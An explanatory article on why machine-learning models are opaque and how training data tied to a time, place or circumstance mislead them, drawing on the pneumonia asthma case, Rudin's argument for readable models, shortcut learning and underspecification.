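# Opaque AI Decisions and Training Data Tied to a Time, Place and Circumstance

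## What are opacity and dataset bias?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when people cannot tell why it produced a particular output. It suffers from dataset bias when the data it learned from differ systematically from the cases it will be used on. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, a short formula that anyone can read may be derived from unrepresentative data. The problems are worse together, because unrepresentative data lead to mistakes and opacity makes those mistakes hard to notice or trace. Both arise because a computer derives the system's decision rules from examples instead of people writing them by hand.

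### Fitting a model and testing it

Take a spam filter. Its developers start with some thousands of emails that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. Each email supplies an input, X (its words, its sender, the number of links), and an outcome, Y (spam or not). The model is a formula that turns X into a score, and it contains adjustable numbers called parameters: how much the word "prize" adds to the score, for instance. At the start the parameters are arbitrary and the scores are useless. The training program runs a batch of emails through the formula, measures how wrong the scores are with a penalty called the loss, shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch. With f for the model and n examples, it is looking for parameters that make this average small:

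(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Language models learn in much the same way, except that the input is a stretch of text and the outcome is the piece of text that comes next.

The developers want a low average error on all the mail the filter will ever handle, but they cannot compute it because they do not have all that mail. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, treats the average on the training data as a practical stand-in. That average can be misleadingly low, because a model with enough parameters can memorise its examples and still fail on new ones. Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they keep some of the sorted emails out of training and score the finished model on them.

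A held-out test catches memorisation but not a fault that the kept-back emails share with all the others. If every email came from one university's server in 2019, so did the kept-back ones, and an accuracy of 98% has been shown only for that university's mail in 2019. Extending it to a bank's mail some years later requires assuming that future cases come from the same source or, in statistical language, from the same probability distribution. The textbook chapter calls this the default assumption of the problems it covers. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) observed in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that real applications often violate it. This is the reason for external validation, a test on data from a place or period that contributed nothing to training.

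Developers often report a model's test result as an AUC ("area under the curve"). Google's machine learning lesson *Classification* explains this as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a filter gives two spam emails scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three legitimate emails scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The spam email scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one legitimate email (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives the same interpretation in medicine, describing the area as the probability that a random person with the disease gets a more suspicious rating than a random person without it.

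AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. The score above which an email goes to the spam folder has to be chosen separately, based on whether losing a business email is worse than letting a little spam into the inbox. Like any test result, AUC describes performance only on the cases used to measure it.

### Dataset bias and prejudice

Dataset bias is broader than bias in the everyday sense of prejudice, and it need not involve anyone's attitude to anyone. The textbook chapter describes a start-up, which some of the chapter's authors had advised, that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from sick patients was easy to get, but blood from healthy older men was not, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A model could then separate the sick samples from the healthy ones almost perfectly, using differences in age, hormone levels, diet and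 drinking that had nothing to do with the disease. A feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but not under other conditions, is called a shortcut. The model would have scored very well on a held-out test, since the held-out samples would have come from the same patients and students.

In *Tutorial*, an overview of reliable machine learning, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) trace dataset bias to how people collect data, often through some form of selection, and to differences in population or policy between where a model is trained and where it is used. Sometimes the selection is a by-product of earlier decisions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of lending, where applicants an older model rejected never receive a loan. Nobody finds out whether they would have repaid, so they are missing from the data for the next model.

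Dataset bias overlaps with social unfairness when the missing or scarce cases come from particular groups of people. Saria and Subbaswamy warn that a model can do very badly on a group with few examples while its overall accuracy stays high. For example, if a model is right 98% of the time on a group that makes up 95% of the test cases, and 60% of the time on a group that makes up the other 5%, its overall accuracy is still about 96%.

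Prejudice can also be present without dataset bias. If a firm's managers have always turned down qualified women and still do, a model that learns from the firm's records to predict whom they will hire may predict very well, because past and future cases match. More representative data would not help, because the data already accurately represent the managers' unjust future decisions.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

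Distribution shift is a change between training and use in how common certain inputs or outcomes are, or in how they are related. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call it dataset shift and complain about the half-dozen other names in circulation, define it as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(X, Y), meaning the probability of each combination of input and outcome. That joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

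P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) = P(X|Y) × P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given an input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of an input given an outcome. Each of the three kinds of shift corresponds to a change in a different factor.

**A change in P(X)**, or covariate shift, means that the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. For example, a phone app learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs, and then a child shows it cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the app learned its parameters from photographs, and training never tested them on drawings.

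**A change in P(Y)**, or label shift, means that some outcomes become more or less common while the cases with each outcome look the same as before. Suppose a clinic's model flags 90% of coughing patients who have flu and 10% of those who don't. In January, when one in five coughing patients has flu, about 69% of flagged patients have it. In July, when one in a hundred does, only about 8% of flagged patients have it. Flu looks the same in both months, and the model has not changed. Its AUC is also unchanged, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients with flu above patients without it, regardless of how many there are of each.

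**A change in P(Y|X)**, or concept shift, means that the correct answer for the same input has changed. The textbook chapter's example is soft drink names, which vary across the United States. In parts of the South, a customer who asks for "a coke" may want any fizzy drink, while in New York that customer wants a cola. An ordering app that learned in one region will get orders wrong in the other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest of the three kinds of shift, and one reason is that the inputs may not change. If everyone agreed overnight to call cats "dogs", a cat detector would still receive the same pictures, even though the correct label had changed.

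The boundaries between these types of shift are not always clear. In the flu example, P(Y|X) also changes, because a cough is weaker evidence of flu in July than in January. The example is still label shift because P(X|Y), which describes how the illness presents, stays the same. Classifying a shift therefore requires knowing which factor stayed fixed, and that takes knowledge of the subject as well as the data.

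Changes in time, place and circumstance cause such shifts, and one dataset can illustrate all three. For example, an online shop might train a recommendation model on its American sales from a single December.

- **Time.** Santa hats sold well that month. Unless somebody updates the model, it will go on recommending them long after Christmas. Distribution shift that happens as time passes is called drift. A language model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing.
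- **Place.** Americans who search for "pants" want trousers. The British want underwear.
- **Circumstance.** This covers whatever else was going on and how the records came to exist. Perhaps toys were half price, a rival's warehouse had flooded, and the shop logged only purchases by customers with an account.

The sales table may not record any of these conditions, but someone who worked in the shop that winter would know about them. Several kinds of shift can also happen at once. A move to Britain, for example, would change both what people search for and what they mean by it. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside simultaneous changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) because they considered them rarer than other shifts and impossible to solve at the time. Such changes may not be rare, however, when a system moves to another country.

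### Where opacity comes from

A customer who asks why the shop offered a Santa hat in March may get no answer for several reasons. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on opacity in machine learning identified three, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises. The first is secrecy, where a company or state conceals how its system works to protect itself and sometimes to deceive. The second is lack of expertise. Reading code is a specialist skill, so most of the people a program affects can't understand it even if it is published. The third is the scale of the calculation, which adjusts so many quantities at once that it does not match the way people reason.

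Scale makes models opaque even to experts. A person can read a spam filter with ten parameters. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), leading models now have hundreds of billions or trillions, and even full access to them may not show what led to a specific output. Reading a trillion numbers at one a second would take over 30,000 years. The larger obstacle is that a single parameter in a large network seldom stands for anything as definite as the word "prize", and its effect depends on many others.

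Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Burrell makes this point, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies it to the governance of AI. A court can order a company to open its files, which addresses secrecy but does little for a reader who lacks the training to understand them and doesn't reduce the scale of the calculation.

Writers disagree about how far anyone is to blame for the opacity that comes with scale. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls opacity intrinsic to these systems. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) responds, in effect, that whoever makes the decisions also chooses the algorithm, and that useful disclosures are often possible even when nobody can explain the model. It adds that an organisation may find inscrutability a convenient way to avoid accountability. The positions are compatible, because a trillion-parameter model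 is intrinsically opaque but somebody still chose to use it for that job.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports a distinction by the philosopher Anders Søgaard between two kinds of opacity. One is not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and the other is not knowing why training gave the network the parameters it has. For example, a filter may block an email because it contains the word "prize". That explains the output, but explaining why the filter gives "prize" so much weight requires looking at the data it was trained on.

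### What an explanation can explain

*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A bank might truthfully state that its lending model relies mostly on income, but that global explanation would be no use to an applicant who lost the loan because of a postcode.

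An explanation of one decision can also be more accurate than an explanation of the whole model. *Scope of Interpretability*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, explains that a model that is complicated overall may behave like a straight line in a small region. If a model's price estimates climb steeply with floor area for small flats and level off for mansions, "each extra square metre adds £5,000" may be right for one flat but badly wrong as a summary of the model. It would also be a mistake to assume that the explanation of one flat's price holds across town.

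An explanation of any scope can be faithful, plausible, both or neither. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An obviously bad one would at least put the judge on guard.

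An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate things to measure, and warns that unfaithful explanations can give people unjustified confidence and obscure how a model fails.

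To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to experiment on the model, for example by deleting the words that the explanation marks as decisive and seeing whether the output changes. Reading the explanation to see whether it makes sense is not enough. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could judge faithfulness that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Few methods would pass every such experiment, since every explanation leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, for a given task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for judging the tone of film reviews but not for answering questions.

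## Why can an accurate but unreadable model be unsafe?

A model can score well on a held-out test and still be dangerous to use. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Treating low-risk patients at home saves money and is safer for them, because hospitals are risky for anyone with a weakened immune system. Rich Caruana, who helped train the project's models as a graduate student and later joined Microsoft Research, described the project two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

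### The asthma rule

The team trained several kinds of model, and a neural network was the most accurate. On one dataset its AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of a patient's features into a probability. On a second dataset the network's lead was only about 0.02.

Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but which anyone could read. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's chance of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so the team asked the doctors on the project about the rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, often straight to intensive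 care. The treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients.

The neural network had learned from the same sort of records, so the team assumed that it had picked up the same pattern. They could retrain it without asthmatics, delete the asthma variable, or relabel the asthmatics as deaths. But all of these fixes depended on knowing that asthma was the problem, and they knew that only because they had happened to see it in a different model. The network might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially good care, and the network would then recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression for the planned trial. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct that by changing one number from negative to positive, or to zero.

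The case is evidence of a danger that people noticed before any patient was harmed. Nobody ever looked inside the network to confirm that it had learned the asthma pattern.

### What the rule could have done

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a region has 10,000 pneumonia patients a year, of whom 1,000 have asthma. All the asthmatics go straight to intensive care, and 5% of them die. Of the other patients, 11% die. If the asthmatics stayed at home, 20% of them would die, but the records contain no such cases.

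A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthmatics. Its developers test it on 3,000 patients whose records they kept out of training, including 300 asthmatics. The model predicts 15 deaths among the asthmatics, and 15 of them did die, so the test shows no error in their predicted risk.

The region's hospitals then adopt the model and send home anyone with a predicted risk below 6%. All 1,000 asthmatics go home, and 200 of them die instead of 50. If nothing changes for the other patients, total deaths rise from 1,040 to 1,190, or from 10.4% to 11.9% of all patients. A hospital manager might attribute the increase to a bad winter. The cause would become obvious only if someone counted deaths among asthmatics separately, and nobody has a reason to do that without knowing that the model treats asthma as protective.

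### Two ways to find a hidden flaw

The model in this example correctly predicts how often patients like these die when they receive the usual care. The hospitals needed to know how often these patients would die without that care. When the hospitals acted on the predictions, they changed the treatment and therefore P(Y|X), the probability of death for a given set of features. This distribution shift made the model's predictions wrong.

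People can discover such a flaw either by finding data in which the pattern breaks, such as records of asthmatics who received ordinary care, or by seeing what the model relies on and recognising that it makes no sense for the purpose. A held-out test provides neither, because the held-out patients received the same care as those in the training data, and the test produces only a score, with no indication of how the model reached its predictions. Caruana points out in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model gets credit for accuracy on the test set when it predicts that asthmatics will do well. Correcting the flaw would therefore probably lower the model's score.

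Data that break the pattern may be impossible to collect. Doctors can't ethically withhold intensive care from asthmatics to find out how many would die. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. If the staff follow the policy strictly, the hospital will never have a record of an untreated patient. Running the model silently alongside the doctors for a year would not help either, because the asthmatics would still go to intensive care and the model's predictions would still be accurate.

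The remaining option is to inspect what the model relies on, but this works only if somebody recognises the mistake. Anyone might question a rule that asthma is good for pneumonia patients, but even a group of doctors could easily miss an odd bend in the curve for blood sodium.

### A model made of curves

By 2015 Caruana and his colleagues had a readable model that did not require giving up accuracy. It was a generalized additive model (GAM), a type that statisticians invented in the 1980s, with some added terms for pairs of features. For a patient with features x₁, x₂ and so on, and a probability of death p, it has the form:

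log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The left-hand side is the log-odds, a way of writing a probability so that contributions can be added up. β₀ is the starting score, which corresponds to the average risk. Each f with one input is a curve that a reader can plot, for example with age along the bottom and points of risk up the side. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An f with two inputs captures the combined effect of two features, and a coloured grid can display it. For example, cancer raises the risk most in the youngest adults, which separate curves for age and cancer could not express.

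The program first fits the one-feature curves and freezes them. It then ranks the possible feature pairs by how well they would account for the remaining errors, and adds the best few.

Caruana and colleagues trained this model on 9,847 patients from one of the 1990s datasets and tested it on another 4,352. Each record had 46 features, and about 11% of the patients had died. The readable model had the highest AUC in their comparison, at 0.857. Without pairs it scored 0.854. Random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees, scored 0.846, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The differences are small, but the readable model lost no accuracy on this problem. It had 56 terms, ten of them pairs, so a doctor willing to take the time could examine every one.

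A starting risk of about 10% is a score of −2.2. In the published model, being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. If the fever adds exactly 1 point and everything else about the patient is average, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%. If asthma then contributed −0.4 (an invented figure), the risk would fall to 22%, and the doctor could see that asthma had lowered it.

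The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. Someone editing the model can set it to zero, which returns this patient's risk to 30%, or make it positive so that asthma adds to the risk. A term of +0.4 would raise the risk to 39%. The right positive value has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contain no asthmatics who went without the extra care.

Caruana recommends keeping suspect features such as asthma in the training data, letting the model become as biased as it can, and editing it afterwards, rather than deleting those features before training. Features overlap, and the pneumonia records also list wheezing and chronic lung disease. If the asthma column is missing, the model can attribute part of asthma's effect to those terms, where it is harder to spot.

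In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, as asthma did. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule learner had found none of these additional patterns, so the 1990s team had not known about them, but they had been right to worry about what else the network might have learned. In the 2024 interview, Caruana said that, with such patterns combined, a 105-year-old with asthma, heart disease and a blocked airway would count as low-risk.

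Other oddities came from how people had kept the records. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the dataset had no recorded values in that range. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal, and the records had them as 0. Risk also jumped at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's activity or insurance, and again at 86. Caruana warns in his lecture slides that jumps at round numbers are almost always due to human behaviour or policy. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* applies this idea by using the same type of model to look for the effects of treatment thresholds in patient data.

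Even a readable model needs careful interpretation. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves describe correlations, and that adding or removing one feature can change the curves for others. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different programs for fitting GAMs can produce different and even contradictory curves with equal accuracy, so a curve reliably describes only the model it comes from. The paper also found that GAMs using only a few features can miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

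### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. A model with the term is unsafe for deciding which patients to send home, but Caruana notes that an insurer predicting how many of its customers will die of pneumonia should keep it. Asthmatics will go on receiving prompt treatment whatever the insurer forecasts, so the insurer can set more accurate prices with a model that includes the pattern.

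A certificate of accuracy therefore has limited value unless it states what the model will be used for. The hospital and the insurer could buy the same software with the same AUC, and only the hospital's use of it would be unsafe.

### Should people insist on readable models?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks nobody should have to make the choice the pneumonia team faced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables whose columns have natural meanings, such as age or number of arrests. She also objects to keeping an opaque model and adding an explanation, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model redundant.

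One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A computer found the list by looking for the smallest value of:

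(share of cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

Here λ is the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A short model also leaves less room for human error. If a clerk mistypes 1% of answers, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake. A judge who can read the model can also see what it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know that. COMPAS is weaker evidence against neural networks, though. Rudin says its documentation suggests it would be readable if the company published it, so its opacity comes from secrecy rather than size.

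Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist because limited data seldom singles out one best model. Many different models fit about equally well, and if that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She calls this set the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. An accurate, readable model isn't guaranteed, though, and finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports her argument with the experience of Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac. His models performed equally well on the test sample with anything from 27 to 36 characteristics, and making them more complicated gained nothing.

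Readability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can fix its data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, using records from as early as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data made a much bigger difference.

She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. A milder rule would only require organisations to report how well readable models do on the same task.

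The philosopher Alex John London disagreed in 2019, arguing that medicine has never met the standard that critics set for opaque models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still not well understood. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. London prefers careful tests of whether something works to a persuasive explanation of why. If a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one, choosing the readable model harms patients.

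London accepts the usual account of the asthma pattern but draws a different lesson from it. He thinks the model was right about death rates under standard care, and the mistake was planning to use it for something else. He would restrict each system to the exact task it was tested for, first on data from varied settings and then in trials that measure patient outcomes. He also worries that people are prone to mistake correlations for causes when they can read a model. For example, someone who sees a curve linking a treatment to survival may start prescribing the treatment.

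London's remedy would probably have caught the asthma flaw, because a trial in which the model decided who went home would have produced data that broke the pattern. But those data would have been the deaths of asthmatics, whereas the rule learner exposed the problem before anyone went home. A trial can also reveal harms that no one reading the model would have thought to look for, but a hospital that can do both has good reason to read the model first.

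When a model can't be both accurate and readable, the choice depends heavily on how much less accurate the readable model is and on who acts on the output. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

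### How much accuracy does readability cost?

For tabular data, choosing a readable model usually means giving up little accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model (GAM) with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reported a similar result on 24 real datasets and also counted how many parts of each model a reviewer would have to inspect.

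| Model | Type | Average AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Opaque: many small decision trees added together | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable: curves and pairs | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Opaque: many small decision trees added together | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Readable: weighted if-then rules | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R (Krishnamoorthy's own) | Readable: weighted short patterns | 0.900 | 140 |

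The explainable boosting machine is a widely used version of the model that Caruana's team applied to pneumonia. It is almost exactly as accurate as the opaque models, but it has more parts than XGBoost. It is readable because its parts combine into curves, while XGBoost spreads the effect of age across hundreds of trees. Models short enough to read in one sitting score about 0.01 lower, which means they put about one more pair in every hundred in the wrong order.

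A model also becomes harder to read as it grows. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues built a second model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It matched the best opaque model, with an AUC of 0.783, but it had over 4,000 terms. They showed only the six terms that mattered most for each of three patients. That is useful for checking one decision, but it wouldn't reveal a bad term that affects only other patients.

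A less favourable comparison comes from *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), in which an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM had 0.900. The paper describes this difference as a real loss in performance. The GAM used splines, a kind of smooth curve that Caruana's team had found to smooth away detail and lose accuracy, so a different GAM might have closed some of the gap.

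The gap may also be growing. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new table immediately. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they typically beat boosted trees such as XGBoost by 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found a typical gain of under 1 point, though on only four datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that tabular foundation models did best on the smaller datasets, even without tuning. It left out datasets with distribution shift, so its ranking doesn't show which models would perform best when conditions change.

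Readable models do worst when the outcome depends on many features in combination. For example, an alarm might sound when an odd number of six switches are on. No single switch or pair of switches is informative, so a model that adds up the effects of single switches and pairs can't predict the alarm. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies such data as the case where GAMs lose accuracy in exchange for readability. Opaque models can fail on such data too. All six models in Krishnamoorthy's study did little better than guessing on an artificial puzzle of this sort.

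Besides any loss of accuracy, readable models can take more computing to develop. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to produce the simplest models took much longer to train. No method was reliably the best for yes-or-no predictions, so developers may have to try several. Some extra computing is a small burden compared with the harm a mistake can do in a hospital or a court.

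### Why images and text are harder

The columns in a table of patients are meaningful because somebody chose to record things like age and temperature. An image consists of pixels. A small photograph of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and a curve showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the chance of a cat would be useless, since the cat could be anywhere in the frame. Adding pairs of pixels to the model would mean choosing among more than 1.2 billion pairs, and a cat's ear covers more than two pixels. As Rudin says, using only a few inputs, which makes a table model readable, makes no sense for pixels.

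Text has a similar problem. If the columns are words, a spam filter that adds up points for words like "prize" works reasonably well. But "I can't say I was disappointed" is praise, and a model that scores each word separately can't detect that, because the meaning depends on how the words are ordered and combined. Neural networks are good at this because they construct their own intermediate features, but those features are unlabeled.

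For images, Rudin redefines readability. Experts explain how they identified a bird by pointing to parts of it, so her group built a network that works similarly. During training, it selects small patches of the training photographs as prototypes, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities. This sum determines the answer, and Rudin reports about the same accuracy as the ordinary networks that her group adapted.

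A person can therefore check which patches matched and how much each match counted. But the layers of a neural network still determine what makes two patches similar. If the network matched two heads because the light in both photographs was similar, the display would look the same as if it had matched them by their markings.

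## Why do models learn the conditions in which data were collected?

A network might match two birds by the light in their photographs because training penalises wrong answers but not right answers reached for bad reasons. If the light, the scanner or the hospital helps predict the answer in the training data, a model that uses it will have a lower average error.

### What training rewards

Take a program that learns to recognise cows in photographs. Suppose it has only two features to work with: whether the picture contains grass and whether it contains a cow-like outline. It is a logistic regression with one weight for each feature. With the usual loss, each photograph changes each weight by:

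step size × (correct answer − predicted probability) × feature value

The correct answer is 1 for a cow and 0 for anything else. The feature value is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent.

Suppose the program is trained on 100 photographs of cows, 95 with grass, and 100 photographs of other things, 10 with grass. The weights start at zero, so the program first gives every photograph a 0.5 probability of showing a cow. Each photograph of a cow with grass then raises the grass weight by half a step, and each photograph of grass without a cow lowers it by the same amount. There are 95 increases and 10 decreases, so the weight rises. The formula doesn't represent whether grass is part of a cow. A large network has far more parameters, but training adjusts them on the same principle.

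If the model stopped using grass to recognise cows, its score would fall on both the training photographs and the held-out test, where the cows also stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of errors on photographs where this pattern doesn't hold. Networks have failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one labelled a green hillside with no animals "a herd of grazing sheep".

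Some shortcuts contain information that the rest of the image lacks. Doctors often draw around a skin lesion in surgical ink when they suspect cancer, and their suspicion may be based on things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. A network trained on these photographs can get the best possible score only by using the ink. It would then be of little help with a new patient whose lesion no doctor has judged yet.

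### Why easily learned features win

A cow's outline is a better guide than grass, but a network takes longer to learn to detect an outline than to detect green. Suppose that early in training its outline detector is crude and responds to 60 of the 100 cows and 30 of the 100 other scenes. The outline weight then gets a net 30 upward pushes while the grass weight gets 85, so the grass weight grows almost three times as fast.

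Once the program has learned to use grass, most of the error that would have improved the outline detector is gone. When it gives a typical cow on grass a probability of 0.95, the error on that photograph is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the photograph's effect on every weight shrinks by the same factor. Only the 15 exceptions (five cows off the grass and ten grassy scenes without cows) still produce large errors. Without them, almost no error would be left to train the program to recognize what a cow looks like. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that the most common loss for classification encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

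"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used at least three features to tell them apart: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

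The feature that is easiest to learn depends on the model's design. A convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used position in this way. Animals also find some features easier to use than others. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to rely on subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly.

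An experiment on breast scans distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can detect it. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) used MRI scans of more than 900 patients from one university hospital and trained networks to identify slices that contained a tumour. They chose the training images so that an irrelevant property always matched the label. In one version, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. On held-out images with the same pattern, both networks they tried were 99% accurate. On patients chosen at random, they were 52% and 55% accurate. The same designs scored 77% and 81% after training on an equal number of patients without the pattern. According to the paper, people can't tell the two scanners' images apart by eye.

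In another version, the type of surgery planned for the patient matched the label just as completely, but accuracy on the random patients was still 74% and 77%, probably because a scan shows the magnet's strength much more plainly than it shows a surgeon's plans. Won and colleagues deliberately created these patterns, so their results show what a network does when it has a perfect shortcut but don't measure how often hospitals' data contain one.

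### Equal scores, different models

When several rules fit the data about equally well, chance can decide which one a model learns. Training usually starts from random parameter values, so two runs on the same data produce different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on a held-out test. These models may behave very differently on other data.

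One of their examples is a forecast of an epidemic from its first few weeks. The standard model has two unknowns: β, the number of people that one infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data reveal only that difference. Consider two diseases:

- Each patient infects 1.1 people a day for one day. The growth rate is 1.1 − 1/1 = 0.1.
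- Each patient infects 0.15 people a day for 20 days. The growth rate is 0.15 − 1/20 = 0.1.

Cases in both epidemics grow by about 10% a day, and no test on data from those weeks could tell them apart. But over the course of the illness, a patient infects an average of 1.1 people in the first epidemic and 3 in the second. In the standard model, the first peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%.

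D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in working systems. They trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, all the copies were close to 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUC varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could get a better or worse model depending on the seed, and could not tell which from the developers' usual test.

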